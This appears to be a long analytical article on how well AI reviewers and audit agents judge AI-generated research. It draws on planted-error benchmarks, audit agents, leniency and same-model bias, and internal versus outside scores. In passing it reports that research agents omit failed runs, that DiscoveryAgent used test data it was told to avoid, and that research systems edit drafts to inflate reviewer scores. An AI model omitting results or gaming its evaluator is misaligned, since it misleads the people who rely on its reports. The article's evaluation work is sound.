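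Planted errors that are too easy to find make the test useless. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the first set was so obvious that it didn't show which models were better. Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system pointed out that it was missing. A research agent's report has the same kind of gap when it leaves out a failed run.

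Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling the Claude, GPT and Gemini models raised the total to 91. Litvak did not measure false alarms, however, so the results don't show how well GPT-5.5 would work as a gate. It made 512 comments with extended reasoning and 704 without, and some were probably wrong.

### The Skepthical benchmark

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured detection and false alarms. They prepared four versions of each of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. One version was unaltered, and the other three usually had four planted errors each, for a total of 357 errors. The table gives examples from the astrophysics papers.

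| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A cited 14.3% becomes 16.5% | An observation becomes a prediction from simulations | An upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract only | 290,000 galaxies become 29,000 in the body only | Two parts of a whole add up to 115% |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A sum becomes a product | A formula adds quantities with different units |
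| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | An expanding phase becomes a contracting one | The abstract contradicts the main text |

Three models from different developers decided whether each review had found each error. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions, all on one paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models counted an error as found and the researcher did not.

The researchers' own reviewer, Skepthical, downloads cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and recomputes numbers with code. The researchers compared it with eleven other systems, including single models and Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7. Some had a one-sentence prompt and others had Skepthical's full instructions. In the table, the false alarm rate is the share of a reviewer's objections to unaltered papers that were clearly false.

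| Reviewer | Prompt | Errors found, astrophysics | False alarms, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False alarms, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | Its own | 71% | 3% | 77% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60% | 9% | 64% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Full | 61% | 3% | 81% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 37% | 1% | 44% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full | 53% | 5% | 72% | 12% |
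| Claude Code | One sentence | 29% | 7% | 34% | 7% |
| Claude Code | Full | 61% | 4% | 73% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 12% | 7% | 11% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full | 37% | 6% | 51% | 23% |

Most false alarm rates were below 10%, but the rate can be misleading. On the machine-learning papers, the full prompt reduced GPT-5.5's clearly false objections from 12 to 9, but its false alarm rate rose because its total objections fell from 131 to 69. A builder may learn more from the number of false objections per sound paper, which fell from 0.8 to 0.6. The false alarm figures are less certain than the detection figures, because the judging models agreed with each other much less and no person checked their decisions.

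Changing only the prompt, from one sentence to the full version, raised Claude Code's detection rate by 32 points on astrophysics papers and 39 on machine learning papers. While reviewing the astrophysics papers, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts with the full prompt and none with the one-sentence prompt, although it had the same tools. Part of the gain may be specific to this test, because the full prompt covers the same four types of error that the researchers planted. A much shorter prompt that just named and illustrated those types produced most of the gain, but it also raised the false alarm rate on the astrophysics papers to 17%. A fair test should therefore include some types of error that the prompt doesn't mention.

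Total scores can hide specific weaknesses. Claude Code could download cited papers but never did, and it found only 27% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, even with the full prompt. Skepthical, which has to download cited papers, found 47%. The severity labels are a poor guide to difficulty. In the machine-learning papers, reviewers found 71% of the subtle general errors, many of them typos, but only 45% of the clear ones.

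This benchmark doesn't test same-model review. The papers were ordinary preprints, and the errors came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro acting on instructions.

### Altered claims in a research record

DiscoveryAgent is a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code so that a separate audit agent can answer a scientist's questions about them. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from the system's final report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. Each alteration changed a number, exaggerated an effect, removed a caveat or described a check that had never happened. Three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) then marked each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

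With access to the full record, Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965, roughly what an auditor would get by finding 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagging one sound claim. Terra and Luna scored slightly lower. With only the report, Sol's score fell to 0.268. Marking every claim as misrepresented would have scored 0.67, so Sol must have missed most of the altered claims. The scoring counted "uncertain" as a miss, even though it was often a reasonable answer without the record.

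All three auditors did worse on reports and records from two other research systems. One alteration removed a coding agent's warning that it had used the same data to choose its model and to measure the model's performance. Evidence of this reuse was still in the files but scattered across separate experiments, and Sol missed the removal in all three audits that included it.

The auditors ran on a different model from the author. DiscoveryAgent's main agent and its internal reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code. Claude models also altered the claims, which is why Queen and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 as the auditor. They did not test the internal reviewer, which ran on the same model as the main agent. In their test, a claim counted as sound if it matched the record, even if the analysis behind it was wrong.

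A second experiment tested whether an audit agent helps people. Eight machine-learning researchers had an hour to find errors in a paper from another DiscoveryAgent project, which contained 36 planted errors. Four had the paper and code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the saved research record and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
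| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but it combines the effects of AI help and a fuller record, and each group had only four people. Even with the audit agent, people found just under 10% of the planted errors on average. Searching a whole paper is much harder than judging a list of 50 claims, so a builder should test the task that the reviewer will do. Queen and colleagues do not name the audit agent's model in their methods, so it is unclear whether the agent ran on the same model as the author.

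Audit agents also found mistakes that nobody had planted. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes as related because their names began with the same letters. In another project, it had downloaded test data that it was supposed to avoid. These cases show that audits can find a research agent's real errors, but they don't show what share of those errors audits find.

### Whether the criticisms are real

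Many evaluations compare a reviewer's accept or reject decisions with those of people. Suppose a person rejects a paper because test data leaked into training, while an AI reviewer rejects it for lacking a baseline that is in the appendix. The decisions match, but the AI reviewer's criticism is false, and an author that acted on it would leave the leak in place. Human decisions are also inconsistent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

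Kim and colleagues therefore had 45 scientists judge 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI reviewers that could read the papers' code and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was and whether enough evidence supported it. The last column gives the share that was correct, highly significant and well supported.

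| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each paper's best human reviewer | 92% | 1.39 | 92% | 48% |
| Each paper's worst human reviewer | 79% | 1.30 | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 97% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 90% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a stricter standard, but it may have helped the AI reviewers, because a reviewer with only five criticisms can leave out its weaker ones.

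AI reviewers commonly said that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude, for example, criticised an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation. The reviewers also asked for things that a field doesn't normally expect, such as the release of internal data from a particle-physics experiment. A builder can screen for false claims of missing content by having a fresh session search the paper and its supplements for whatever the reviewer says is missing.

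Agreement with human criticisms is also a poor test of whether a criticism is correct. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, yet 82% of those were correct. A benchmark that treated the human reviews as complete would count all of these unmatched criticisms as false alarms. The three AI reviewers came from three different developers, yet about 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for two people.

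### Why the author's own errors may be harder

A planted error often contradicts something else in the paper. If the abstract mentions 140 galaxies and the table lists 14, the reviewer only has to compare them. A research agent's misunderstanding can affect the plan, the code and the text without creating a contradiction, and a reviewer running on the same model may share it.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared planted and natural errors. They trained small models on step-by-step solutions to multiplication and Sudoku problems. Some solutions contained a planted error, followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then tested how often the models recognised new planted errors and how often they recognised natural errors, made by another copy of the same starting model trained only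 on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The gap does not seem to come from planting the wrong kinds of error. For at least 95% of the natural multiplication errors in a sample, the program that planted errors produced exactly the same wrong step within 10,000 tries. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned to recognise errors in the contexts where they tend to make them.

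These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the errors appeared partway through a solution they were completing, rather than in work they were reviewing in a fresh context. The gap may be much smaller for a frontier model. No unrelated model judged the same errors, so natural errors may simply be harder for every model.

Even a moderate gap between the reviewer's acceptance rates for planted errors and for the research agent's own errors would matter. Suppose 70 of 100 results are correct and the reviewer accepts 63 of them. If it accepts 20% of planted errors, the builder would expect 91% of the accepted work to be correct, but if it accepts 60% of the agent's own errors, only 78% is. A poor score on planted errors is therefore a good reason to reject a same-model reviewer, but a good score is not enough to approve it.

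### A test built from the author's real mistakes

A better test uses errors that the research agent made without being asked to. The builder gives outside experts a random sample of the agent's finished projects, along with the code and logs. The sample should not depend on what the reviewer has already flagged or approved, because that would decide the reviewer's score in advance. The experts should record the faults before they see any AI review, or they may find mainly what the AI found.

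Two experts should confirm each fault separately, with a rerun or a third person to settle disagreements. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but most criticisms were correct, so much of that agreement could be due to chance.

The experts then repair each confirmed fault, changing nothing else in the project except the results that the repair affects. The reviewer judges the faulty and repaired versions in separate sessions. If it raises the same objection to both, it has not detected the fault. If it raises a new objection, an expert should check that objection before counting it as a false alarm. New faults found this way should not count towards the detection rate, because counting them would favour the reviewer that found them.

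The builder can also plant similar kinds of errors in the repaired versions and test a reviewer from another developer on everything. The figures here are invented.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Author's own errors found | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the author | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Another developer's model | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

The same-model reviewer looks better when only planted errors are counted. The author's own errors are harder for both reviewers to detect, but the same-model reviewer's detection rate drops by 25 percentage points more than the other reviewer's, which suggests that it shares some of the author's blind spots. Measuring its own-error excess would also require confirmed errors from other research agents.

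The main obstacle is the expert time required. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists spent about 4.3 hours on each assessment of a paper's reviews. At that rate, two experts checking 50 projects would need 430 hours in total, and finding faults from scratch would probably take longer. A builder with less time could start with one kind of fault that reruns and scripts can mostly confirm, such as test data leaking into training. The builder should keep the confirmed errors out of the reviewer's prompts and training data so that they can be reused when either model changes.

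## Comparing internal scores with outside evaluation

Hiring experts to find a research agent's mistakes is expensive, so builders often validate a reviewer against conference decisions, which are public and free. If the reviewer agrees with the conference about human-written papers, the builders use it to score their own system's papers. The builders of a few systems also publish outside judgements of their generated papers, and these can differ widely from the internal scores.

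### Predicting conference decisions

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* tested the AI Scientist's reviewer, o4-mini, on papers submitted to ICLR. One set of 1,000 papers dated from 2017 to 2024, so the decisions may have been in o4-mini's training data. Another set came from 2025, after that data ended. For a human comparison, the team used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which some submissions went to two committees, and measured how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's.

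In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so random guessing scores 50%. The false acceptance rate f and the false rejection rate r are calculated as if the conference's decisions were correct. But conferences also reject sound papers they find unoriginal, so these rates measure agreement with a conference, not the ability to find errors.

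| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | 1 − f − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% | 0.31 |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% | 0.31 |

On the 2025 papers, o4-mini separated accepted from rejected papers about as well as a second human committee did, but it applied a much lower standard for acceptance. Its mistakes were usually accepting papers that the conference had rejected, whereas the second committee usually erred by rejecting papers that the first had accepted.

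The paper also reports a higher F1 score for o4-mini than for humans, 0.67 against 0.49 on the 2025 papers. But a lenient reviewer can get a high F1 score when many of the papers deserve acceptance. The conference had accepted 44% of the 2025 set, so a reviewer that accepted every paper would have scored 0.61.

The accepted papers were also final versions, which their authors could revise after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. Some of o4-mini's success may therefore be due to the extra polish in the accepted papers.

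### When most papers are weak

A lenient reviewer does more harm when few of the papers deserve acceptance. If p is the share that do, the share of accepted papers that deserve it is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f)

If a research system writes 100 papers and 10 of them deserve acceptance, o4-mini would accept about 8 of those 10 and about 40 of the other 90 at its 2017–2024 rates. Of the papers it accepts, 17% would deserve it. At its 2025 rates, the share would be 15%. For the ICLR papers, 35 to 44% of which had been accepted, the same calculation gives 50 to 56%.

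A human committee with the error rates in the table would also do poorly, accepting about 5 of the 10 good papers and 15 of the other 90. Only about a quarter of the papers it accepted would be good enough. The true share of good papers may be lower than the assumed 10%. The AI Scientist's developers picked three papers to send to a workshop and judged that none met the standard of the main conference.

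A reviewer's leniency depends heavily on its model and prompt. The team tried several versions of the reviewer on ICLR papers. The last column shows the 10% example applied to each version.

| Reviewer | False acceptance | False rejection | Accepted papers that deserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 88% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 65% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 45% | 15% | 17% |
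| o4-mini, told to accept when unsure | 88% | 0% | 11% |
| o4-mini, told to reject when unsure | 18% | 41% | 27% |

Most of the error rates are uncertain by 7 to 11 percentage points, so the last column is rough, especially for GPT-4o, which accepted very few papers. Still, changing one instruction moved o4-mini's false acceptance rate from 18% to 88%. The team kept the neutral prompt because neither instruction clearly improved overall performance. For a gate that receives mostly weak papers, the strict instruction would have been better, although it rejects more good papers.

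Newer models also differ in leniency. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) removed any sign of the decision from 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, then had three models review all of them with the same instructions. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third as talks.

| Reviewer | Median score, accepted papers | Median score, rejected papers |
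|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 6 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but Gemini's scores were about two points higher than the other models' for both groups. With a threshold of 6, a typical rejected paper would pass Gemini's review and fail the other two. None of the models' scores distinguished the talks from the posters, although the human scores did. A reviewer that can screen out weak papers may therefore be poor at picking the best of several good ones.

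### Why agreement on human papers does not carry over

A reviewer that matched a conference's judgements on every human-written paper could still misjudge generated ones. Clear writing and a full set of experiments take people effort, so in human-written papers they tend to accompany careful work. They are much less informative in generated papers, because a language model can write a fluent paper around an experiment that failed or never ran. Many research systems also edit their drafts to raise the reviewer's score, which the people who wrote old conference papers had no chance to do. A test on human-written papers also cannot show whether a reviewer favours its own model's work, because the test includes none of that work.

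Schmidgall and colleagues adapted Agent Laboratory's reviewer from the one in the 2024 version of The AI Scientist. That earlier reviewer was right about 65% of ICLR 2022 papers, compared with 66% for people. They had Agent Laboratory write 15 papers, using each of three models to write one paper on each of five questions. Ten PhD students reviewed three papers each, so each paper received an average of two reviews.

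The automated reviewer's average of 6.1 out of 10 was slightly above the 5.9 of a typical accepted NeurIPS paper, while the students' average of 3.8 was about two points below that benchmark. The automated scores were higher than the students' on every criterion. They averaged 3.6 out of 4 for clarity, compared with the students' 2.4, and 2.9 for soundness, compared with 1.9.

Subtracting 2.3 from every score would bring the reviewer's average down to the students', but it would not change the reviewer's ranking of the models, which was the reverse of theirs. The reviewer gave the papers by GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview average scores of 6.2, 6.0 and 5.9, while the students gave them 3.5, 3.8 and 4.0. The differences between models are small and rest on about ten student reviews per model, so they could be due to chance. Still, they give a builder no reason to trust the internal ranking,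 and Schmidgall and colleagues also report that the human scores did not predict the automated ones.

### Three papers at a workshop

The outside test of The AI Scientist was smaller. The team submitted three papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results, with the organisers' consent. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned. The other two papers did not meet the threshold.

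The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. At that rate, three typical submissions would produce at most one acceptance about 22% of the time, so one success in three is an ordinary result. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved, says in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, calls its papers "okay but not great" in the same article.

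The three papers were also not typical of the system's output. To get the successful one, people chose one of 25 ideas, one of eight experiments on that idea and one of 24 write-ups. The result shows that the system can produce a workshop-standard paper, but not how often it does.

The internal reviewer agreed with the outside reviewers about these papers. With its usual prompt, o4-mini rated all three below the standard of a leading conference, as the team's own researchers did. With a prompt recalibrated for workshops, it rated one paper above the workshop's standard, the same one the workshop's reviewers favoured. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random choice among the three would have matched theirs a third of the time.

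Outside reviewers who read only the paper can miss the same faults as an internal reviewer. When the team examined the code behind the successful paper, it found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The workshop's reviewers asked for a clearer motivation and for tests on other architectures and tasks, but the team's account of their comments does not mention the overlap. One reviewer also described the method as acting on the network's hidden states, when it acted on the inputs, a mistake made easier by the paper's unclear wording. A builder who wants outsiders to evaluate the science, and not just the manuscript, has to give them the code.

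### Inside and outside scores side by side

The table adds three systems described earlier. Scores are out of 10 unless it says otherwise.

| System | Author model | Reviewer model | Internal score | Outside score | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | GPT-4o | Apparently the same | 6.2 | 3.5 | 5 papers |
| Agent Laboratory | o1-mini | Apparently the same | 6.0 | 3.8 | 5 papers |
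| Agent Laboratory | o1-preview | Apparently the same | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5 papers |
| The AI Scientist | Claude and OpenAI models | o4-mini | 1 of 3 above the workshop bar | 1 of 3 above the workshop bar | 3 papers chosen by people |
| CycleResearcher | Mistral-Nemo, trained | Mistral-Large-2, trained | About 7.0 | 4.8 | Each paper the best-scored of 100 attempts |
| Co-Scientist | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.0 | All in the top 30 | 3 of 5 inhibited cancer cells | 5 drugs chosen by experts |
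| Fujimura's system | GPT-6.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.0 out of 5 for verifiability | 4.3 and 2.8 out of 5, from two models | 5 papers |

Where the two scores use the same scale, the internal one is always higher. The gaps can't be compared directly, because the internal reviewers had different material and some systems used the reviewer to improve or select the papers. High internal scores are sometimes right, since human reviewers also rated ScientistTwo's finished papers about as highly as accepted human-written ones.

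The Co-Scientist result provides little evidence that a higher Elo rating means a better hypothesis, because nobody tested lower-ranked drug candidates for comparison. The five drugs might have done just as well if the experts had chosen them from an unranked list.

### Whether newer models write better papers

The AI Scientist's developers report that newer models write better papers, a claim based entirely on scores from o4-mini. The scores rise with the author model's release date, which accounts for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). The developers expect newer models to improve future versions of the system too.

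Each point in that comparison is an average of only three or six papers, all based on three ideas. The reported p-value is below 0.00001, but an R² of 0.517 across 13 averages, roughly the number in the chart, would give a p-value of about 0.006. The calculation therefore probably treats papers by the same model as independent. The finding that more computing time improves papers has a similar problem, because its error bars treat five reviews of each of six papers as 30 independent results.

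The larger uncertainty is what the scores measure. Newer models also write more fluently, so some of the rise could come from better presentation. In the rewriting experiment by Baumann and colleagues, better presentation was enough to raise AI reviewers' scores. No human reviewers scored papers across the range of models, so the trend has no outside check.

There is some evidence elsewhere that newer models may write better papers. The team read papers from the template-based version and agreed with the reviewer that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the best ones and GPT-4o the next best. In Agent Laboratory, the students also preferred papers by the newer o1 models to those by GPT-4o, but a builder relying on its internal reviewer would have concluded the opposite.

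### Five judges and no human scores

Some systems use several judges to avoid depending on a single model's opinion. *AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that received the central idea, references and datasets behind each of 22 published papers and wrote its own version. Five models then each compared every generated paper with the published one 16 times, rating the generated paper from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better).

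GPT-4o was the most lenient judge, rating 82% of the generated papers as comparable to the published ones (a score of −1 or higher), while Claude 3.5 and o3-mini did so for only 14%. In the system's standard setup, Claude models ran the experiments and GPT-4o wrote the papers, so GPT-4o's higher ratings appear to reflect a bias toward its own writing.

A second set of results suggests another explanation. To validate the judges, Tang and colleagues had them compare 32 pairs of ICLR submissions, each with one accepted and one rejected paper. A positive score meant the judge preferred the accepted paper. The table shows the four models that took part in both tests, and its last column divides the size of the second score by the first.

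| Judge | Accepted against rejected | Generated against published | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | −0.53 | 1.7 |
| o3-mini | 0.70 | −1.51 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.99 | −1.58 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.69 | −1.70 | 2.5 |

GPT-4o gave scores close to zero in both tests, so more of its scores stayed above a fixed cut-off of −1. Relative to the gap between its scores for accepted and rejected papers, it marked the generated papers down about as much as Claude 3.5 did. In every judge's scores, the generated papers trailed the published ones by more than rejected papers trailed accepted ones. The published papers were mostly highly cited, so this was a demanding comparison.

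In Tang and colleagues' results, these four models preferred the accepted paper in 81 to 91% of pairs, although they write in one place that their judges matched ICLR's decisions perfectly. This is a good result for human-written papers, but it doesn't show that the judges are right about generated papers, because the study gives no human scores for those.

The system's most surprising result is that the same judges gave higher scores to papers when the system chose its own idea than when it followed a given one. But on a subset of only about six tasks, another model rated the correctness of the code slightly lower when the system chose the idea (2.25 out of 5, against 2.5). A paper on a different idea is also harder to compare with the published one, so the higher scores may not mean better research.

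### Thousands of scientists and three model judges

Research systems also score ideas before running any experiments, and those scores can be nearly useless for choosing between ideas. In one published run of The AI Scientist, Claude Sonnet 3.5 rated how interesting its own ideas were. It gave 25 of the first 27 a 9 out of 10, and the other two an 8.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared model judges with people on a much larger scale. They gave 26 models the research questions and background from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had them propose hypotheses. Each preprint's author received five hypotheses about their own question and rated each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as their willingness to pursue it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139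 sets of ratings.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that could search the literature rated the hypotheses using the same instructions. None of their ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. The models mostly gave scores a little above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely changed this. Search helped somewhat, and o4-mini reached the highest correlation.

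The judges did no better at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. The searching version of o4-mini was right 55% of the time for probability, 43% for novelty and 41% for feasibility, compared with 50% for guessing. Bao and colleagues attribute the poor results on novelty to the judges' tendency to give both hypotheses nearly the same score.

Training on the scientists' ratings helped more. Qwen3-14B models trained this way picked the right hypothesis 62 to 69% of the time in biology and social science. For comparison, pairs of human conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, although judging whole papers is a different task.

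The scientists' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Each scientist rated ideas about their own work, and they were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, even though they found those ideas less novel. A model trained on their ratings could learn the same preference. The ratings were also predictions, since nobody tested the hypotheses. A builder could use such a model to guess which ideas scientists will like, but experiments are still needed to show which are true.

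### Separating same-model bias from leniency

A generally lenient reviewer gives high scores to everyone's papers, while same-model bias raises its scores only for papers by its own model. To separate the two, a builder needs internal and outside scores for both groups of papers:

same-model bias = (internal − outside, own model's papers) − (internal − outside, other models' papers)

Suppose a reviewer gives its own model's papers an average of 6.0 and other models' papers 5.8, while people give both groups 4.0. The reviewer overrates its own model's papers by 2.0 points, of which 1.8 are general leniency and 0.2 are same-model bias. The other models should write their papers within the same research system, because differences in how the papers were edited could otherwise look like bias.

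Agent Laboratory's results show how much its reviewer overrated papers apparently written by its own model, but not how it would have scored other models' papers, so they cannot separate same-model bias from general leniency. CycleResearcher had a gap of about the same size between internal and outside scores, 2.2 points, even though its writing and reviewing models came from different starting models. A gap of two points is therefore not enough to show same-model bias, particularly when the system has also used the reviewer to train the writing model or choose the papers.

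The AI Scientist allows a better comparison. In 2024, GPT-4o reviewed papers that it and three other models had written from the same three templates. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports o4-mini's scores for what appear to be almost the same papers. The table averages the scores over the three templates.

| Author model | Score from GPT-4o | Score from o4-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
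| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.77 | 3.09 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 3.29 | 2.69 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 3.22 | 2.68 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.20 | 1.19 | 1.01 |

GPT-4o gave higher scores than o4-mini to papers by all four authors, but the difference was not especially large for its own papers. It also scored Claude's papers above its own. These results are evidence against a strong same-model bias in overall scores, though the comparison is limited because o4-mini comes from the same developer and might share GPT-4o's preferences.

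If GPT-4o reviewed its own papers in Agent Laboratory, it gave them 6.2, almost three points more than it gave its own papers in The AI Scientist. Sharing a model cannot explain that difference, because GPT-4o would have been both author and reviewer in both systems. More likely causes are the papers themselves, the changes to the reviewer's prompt, and Agent Laboratory's practice of editing drafts to raise their scores.

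Tang and colleagues also ran their system on seven research problems, once with Claude 3.5 as the research agent and once with GPT-4o. All the judges, including GPT-4o, gave the Claude version higher average scores. The gap was 0.25 points when Claude 3.5 was the judge, compared with 0.18 for o3-mini and 0.14 for Claude 3.7. Any bias Claude 3.5 had towards its own work was therefore very small compared with the variation in scores between papers. The system normally uses GPT-4o to write the final text, so the two versions may have shared a writing style.

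The ICLR 2026 comparison measures only leniency, because people wrote the papers that all three models reviewed. If Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote and reviewed papers in a research system and scored them two points higher than human reviewers did, the gap could come entirely from the leniency it already shows towards human-written papers. A builder can easily check for this by having the reviewer score some recent conference papers and comparing its average score with the human average.

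None of these comparisons measures whether a reviewer misses more of its own model's errors, because overall scores also reflect writing and originality.

### Using an internal score to predict an outside one

A builder who has both scores for a sample of papers can use them to predict how people would rate a new paper. If c is the correlation between the two scores, and both vary by the same amount, the prediction is

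expected human score = average human score + c × (internal score − average internal score)

Agent Laboratory's papers averaged 6.1 from its internal reviewer and 3.8 from human reviewers. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.15, which Baumann and colleagues found between AI and human scores on other papers, a paper that the internal reviewer scored at 8.1, two points above average, would have an expected human score of only 4.1. With a correlation of 0.35, the expected score would be 4.5. A high internal score is therefore weak evidence that a human reader will like the paper, though it is still a reason to have someone read it.

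Most systems have had too few papers scored by people to estimate the correlation reliably. If the measured value is 0.35, the true one could plausibly be from −0.2 to 0.7 with 15 papers, and from 0.16 to 0.51 with 100. The sample should be random and include papers that the reviewer rejected. If people score only the papers with the highest internal scores, those scores will be close together, and the measured correlation may be low even if the reviewer is useful. The builder should also repeat the comparison after changing the author model, the reviewer or its prompt, since any of these can change how far the internal scores are from the human ones.
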